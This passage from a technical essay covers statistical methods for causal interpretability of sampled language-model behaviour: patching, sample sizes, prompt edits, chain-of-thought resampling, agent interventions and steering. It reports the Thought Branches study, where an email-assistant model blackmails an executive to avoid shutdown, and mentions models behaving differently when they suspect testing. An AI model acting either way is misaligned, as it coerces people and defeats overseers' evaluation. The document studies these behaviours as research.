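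After the split, the activations differ partly because the texts differ. A head that attends to "Lille" in one sample and "Lyon" in another will have different outputs, and patching in the output from the "Lille" sample may make the model go on to describe Lille. This would show that the head carries information about a word the model has already written, but not that the head caused the model to write it.

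The argument assumes that the same input always gives the same activations, which isn't quite true of many servers. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a measurement by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token. The model produced 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd. The calculations varied slightly with server load, and software that removed this dependence produced a single text. Activations before such a split differ slightly between runs, but patching them from one run into another would only transfer the numerical error.

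Components do determine how probable the behaviour is from a given point onwards:

p(t) = probability of the behaviour, given the prompt and the first t tokens of the response

Suppose the model starts by naming the building's architect in 40% of its responses. It goes on to give the false city in 60% of these and in 10% of the others, so the overall rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%. The researcher can ask why the model names the architect so often, and why it is more likely to give the false city after doing so. The weights and the text so far determine both probabilities, so patching can help explain them.

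If the behaviour depends only on the next token, a researcher can calculate its probability from the logits. If it depends on text the model has yet to write, she usually has to estimate that probability, p(t), by sampling, because the log probability of one chosen response covers only one of the wordings that could show the behaviour.

### How many responses to sample

The basic experiment fixes a prompt, or a prompt and the start of a response. The researcher samples many continuations with an intervention and many without it, and counts how often the behaviour occurs in each arm:

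effect = rate with the intervention − rate without it

The 95% margin of error of a rate p estimated from n responses is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an estimated rate of 30% from 30 responses, this is 16 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 14% and 46%. Detecting a small difference between two arms takes many more responses. The table shows how many responses give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% at the 5% significance level.

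| New rate | Responses in each arm |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 60 |
| 20% | about 290 |
| 25% | about 1,250 |

Rare behaviours are hard to rule out. A behaviour with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 responses. If a researcher patches a component into a model that lacks the behaviour and doesn't see it in 300 responses, the patch could still have raised the rate to about 1%.

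Testing every one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, with 290 responses per head, would take about 42,000 responses plus a shared baseline. About 7 heads would pass the 5% test by chance even if none had any effect, so the researcher would have to retest the heads that passed on new samples. She also needs a fresh baseline if she chose the prompt because of its results. If most similar prompts have lower rates of false answers, a prompt that gave 15 false answers out of 30 probably has a true rate below 50%, and its observed rate would tend to fall in a second sample even without an intervention.

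More samples from one prompt can't replace a range of prompts. If she samples 300 responses to one question and the behaviour appears in 30% of them, she knows that question's rate to within about 5 points. But if the rates for different buildings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over buildings could be 40 points away from that rate. With one response to each of 300 randomly chosen questions, she would know the average to within about 5 points, but she would learn almost nothing about any one question. The same applies to interventions, since a patch may have a large effect on one prompt and none on another. To make a claim about buildings in general, she has to calculate the effect for each prompt and base the margin of error on how much it varies between prompts.

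### Editing the prompt

The simplest intervention is to change the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates this. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. An investigator model reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, in which it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how much the behaviour's rate changes. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

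In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit changes a behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. With thirty responses, chance alone would almost never produce a 50-point change. The false labels are less reliable, because a real fall from 65% to 35% would measure as 15 points or less in about one experiment in nine. They also filter out unstable behaviours, such as a story's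 protagonist changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial edit, because these may have no cause that can be usefully described.

They used the claims to test three tools that translate a model's activations into features or written descriptions. An AI agent predicted whether each edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and a tool. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, whichever of three model families the agent came from. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive, and that researchers should ideally test these claims by changing the prompt or the activations.

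The result doesn't count against patching, because Karvonen and colleagues let the agent read activations but not change them. Changing them would have come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict.

The claims were also used as training data. Models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour got better at it, including on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same data, it predicted just as well, so the improvement isn't evidence that a model can inspect its own computation.

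Prompt edits can identify which parts of the input cause a behaviour, but not which model components produce it. The experiment with the parameter names shows that the names matter, but not which heads attend to them or where in the model the error arises. It does provide the two nearly identical prompts that patching needs, with error rates of 87% and 3%. A researcher could run Gemma on the original code, patch in one component's activations from the renamed version, and sample enough responses to see whether the error becomes rarer.

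Some causes are hard to test by editing the prompt. For example, a model might behave well because it suspects it is being tested, without writing this down. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the blog post, one of the researchers points out that a clean test would require a scenario that looks real and offers a chance to do serious harm. Such scenarios are difficult to write. CHIVE's behaviours are easier to test by design, because each one depends on something in the prompt that the investigator can edit.

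### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the outcome may depend on a choice made partway through. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a way to find such choices by sampling new continuations from each token of a response and looking for tokens where the distribution of final answers suddenly changes.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the idea to whole sentences. They chose 10 maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started from just before it. From the second group, they used only continuations whose replacement sentence had a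 different meaning, because a paraphrase would not test whether the sentence mattered. A sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final answers in the two groups, so 0 means that replacing the sentence makes no difference to the distribution of answers.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations mattered most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. But choosing a plan may commit the model to a calculation, in which case the plan determines the answer.

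In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which overlooks a leading zero. Sentence 13 of its reasoning was a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and at that point the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer didn't reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

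Even with 100 continuations per sentence, two neighbouring rates near 50% can differ by up to about 14 points by chance. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the fluctuation along a response is this kind of noise. They sampled 200 continuations at every step for 100 multiple-choice questions in two 8-billion-parameter models, and 1,000 for two of the questions in one model. The noise was almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. With more samples, most of the small swings disappeared, but a few sharp changes remained.

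In the smooth stretches, a researcher can take fewer samples, because samples at neighbouring positions estimate nearly the same probability. Bigelow and colleagues pooled samples between the sharp changes, which made 30 samples at every fourth token about as accurate as 100 without pooling. At the largest changes, however, pooling was slightly less accurate than using the raw data. A researcher most wants to locate these changes, so she should sample more heavily around them.

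When a sentence is removed, the model may also write the same thing again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this in a scenario where a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. If a removed idea came back, they resampled from that point until it stayed away, and counted the attempts. Later reasoning can make up for a removed sentence, much as backup heads can make up for an ablated one, so a measure that ignores this will understate the sentence's effect.

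Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and the blackmail decision hardly changed without them. Their importance scores were only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a score of 0.002 corresponds to a change of about 3 percentage points. Chance differences between two groups of 100 samples would produce an average score of about 0.01, so scores this low are not evidence of an effect. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues take this as evidence that the stated wish to survive didn't drive the decision, but they add that an unstated motive could still be present in the activations. They also studied only a few specific scenarios, so their results are weak evidence about self-preservation in other scenarios, despite the many samples.

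Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other responses usually had little effect on the final decision. Sentences the model had produced at that point, selected for the same meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The model seems to ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit its reasoning, so if a handwritten edit has little effect, that is poor evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

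They also moved reasoning from one prompt to another, a method they compare to activation patching. A model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took a chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They attached its first few sentences to the same question without the hint and sampled 100 answers. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint acted through many slightly biased steps, so no single sentence would have explained the outcome.

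### Resampling, forcing and deleting steps

The same questions arise for agents, which are models that act in steps, such as searching a database, reading the result and calling another tool. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) defines five interventions on an agent's run: resampling a step's action, forcing a particular action, forcing a particular tool result, changing the context, and changing the policy the agent uses to choose actions. Because the agent's later choices are random, each intervention gives a distribution of outcomes, which the researcher estimates by running the agent many times.

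Mahale adopts these five and mainly uses resampling, but rejects deleting a step because it puts the system in a state it would not normally reach, which is also the usual objection to mean ablation. If a search is deleted from an agent's history, the agent may fail because the history no longer makes sense, even if the search result was unimportant. To learn what the agent would do without the search, a researcher could instead force the tool to return an error, which can happen in ordinary use.

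Resampling only uses actions the agent might have taken, so it can't test a step at which the agent always does the same thing. The new action is the same as the old one, and the measured effect is zero however important the step is. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often resampling changed the action. Forcing a different action would test such a step, but with an action the agent would never choose.

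Mahale uses a simulated four-step run to show another problem. The first and third steps do nothing. The second is a search that returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the search result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of their results. In the run that the researcher wants to explain, both results are 1, so the outcome is 1. The table shows the average effect of resampling each step. The first two columns of effects are Mahale's and compare the new outcomes with the actual one. The last column, derived from the same model, compares them with the outcomes of new runs that keep the original step.

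| Resampled step | New random numbers later | Same random numbers later | New runs with and without the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (does nothing) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Third (does nothing) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, the useless first step appears as important as the search, because resampling it also gives the search a new result. Mahale avoids this by reusing the random numbers from the original run. Bogdan and colleagues avoid it by comparing two groups of continuations that both use new random numbers. This comparison is the natural choice for explaining a rate, while reusing random numbers is better for explaining one particular run.

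Reusing the random numbers can also hide a real effect. In about 10% of runs, the tool call reverses the search result. In those runs, changing the search from 1 to 0 with the same random numbers changes the tool call from 0 to 1, so the outcome stays at 0.5. The search acts through two routes that cancel, like the drive and suppressor in the earlier example, so its net effect is exactly zero.

Reusing random numbers in a language model is also difficult once the text has changed. A random number selects a token by its place in a list of probabilities, and a small change near the start of the list shifts everything after it. Mahale calculated how often two runs would still pick the same token when their probabilities differed by a total variation distance of 0.18, which allows agreement at most 82% of the time. Reusing the random number gave agreement between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending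 on the vocabulary size and the shape of the distribution. A method that chooses the two tokens jointly reached 82% in every case, but it has to calculate both sets of probabilities at each step. Mahale tested these methods only on simulated chains and artificial distributions, not on a working agent.

### Changing activations and sampling the responses

These text edits don't identify a component. To identify one, a researcher can fix a prompt and the start of a response, patch or ablate a component at the last token, and sample many continuations with and without the change. She should do the same with random components or directions of similar size, and repeat it all on many prompts. The patched activation has to come from a different prompt, a different model or an average, because other responses with the same start have the same activations at that token.

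She also has to decide how long to keep the intervention active. If she intervenes at only one position, any effect on the outcome passes through that position, but if she also intervenes at every new token, the effect may come from much later in the response.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, combined an activation intervention with repeated sampling in Llama-3.2 3B Instruct. For a chosen answer to a question, they sampled 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that didn't, and calculated the contrast direction between the two groups. They added this direction at a starting token in a fixed response and at every token generated afterwards. For each starting token, they sampled 10 continuations and subtracted the answer's normal rate from its rate under the intervention.

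In one problem, a seller makes a 10% profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model's response ended with a 3% loss. Adding the direction for the correct answer often worked until token 114, where the model wrote "loss", and almost never worked after that. The intervention tended to work better at points in the response where the correct answer was already more probable (a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales). Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer before it has committed to an answer.

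A floor effect could produce much of this pattern. If the direction always added 3 to the logit difference in favour of the correct answer, it would raise a probability of 50% by 45 percentage points but a probability of 0.1% by only 2. A rate of 50% measured from 10 continuations also has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, and the steering experiment covered only four questions.

Differences between the texts also affect the direction. Zur and colleagues took it from the token position that best separated the two groups of responses, which was token 200 in this example. They note that the final answer had probably appeared by then, so the direction may represent an answer the model has written more than how it chooses one.

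A second experiment gives better evidence that activations contain information about outcomes that are still undecided. Zur and colleagues trained probes on 10 questions to predict the distribution of final answers from the activations at each token. The probes did better with Llama's activations than with another model's activations on the same text (a divergence of 0.11 compared with 0.19). Llama's activations therefore seem to contain information about its likely answers that is harder to get from the text alone. Like other probing results, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

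*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a readout of the activations at the last 12 tokens of an agent's reasoning predicted how decided the agent was about its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole state at those 12 tokens with the state from a case that favoured another action changed the action in 25.0% of pairs and produced the intended action in 20.8%.

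The second figure is more informative because damaging the model can also change the agent's action. Skipping a single attention or MLP block did so in up to 29.2% of cases. These experiments forced the agent to act immediately, so they measure its preference at that point, not what it would do after more reasoning. Sampling full continuations after the same replacement would show whether the change lasts or whether the agent returns to its original choice as it reasons further.
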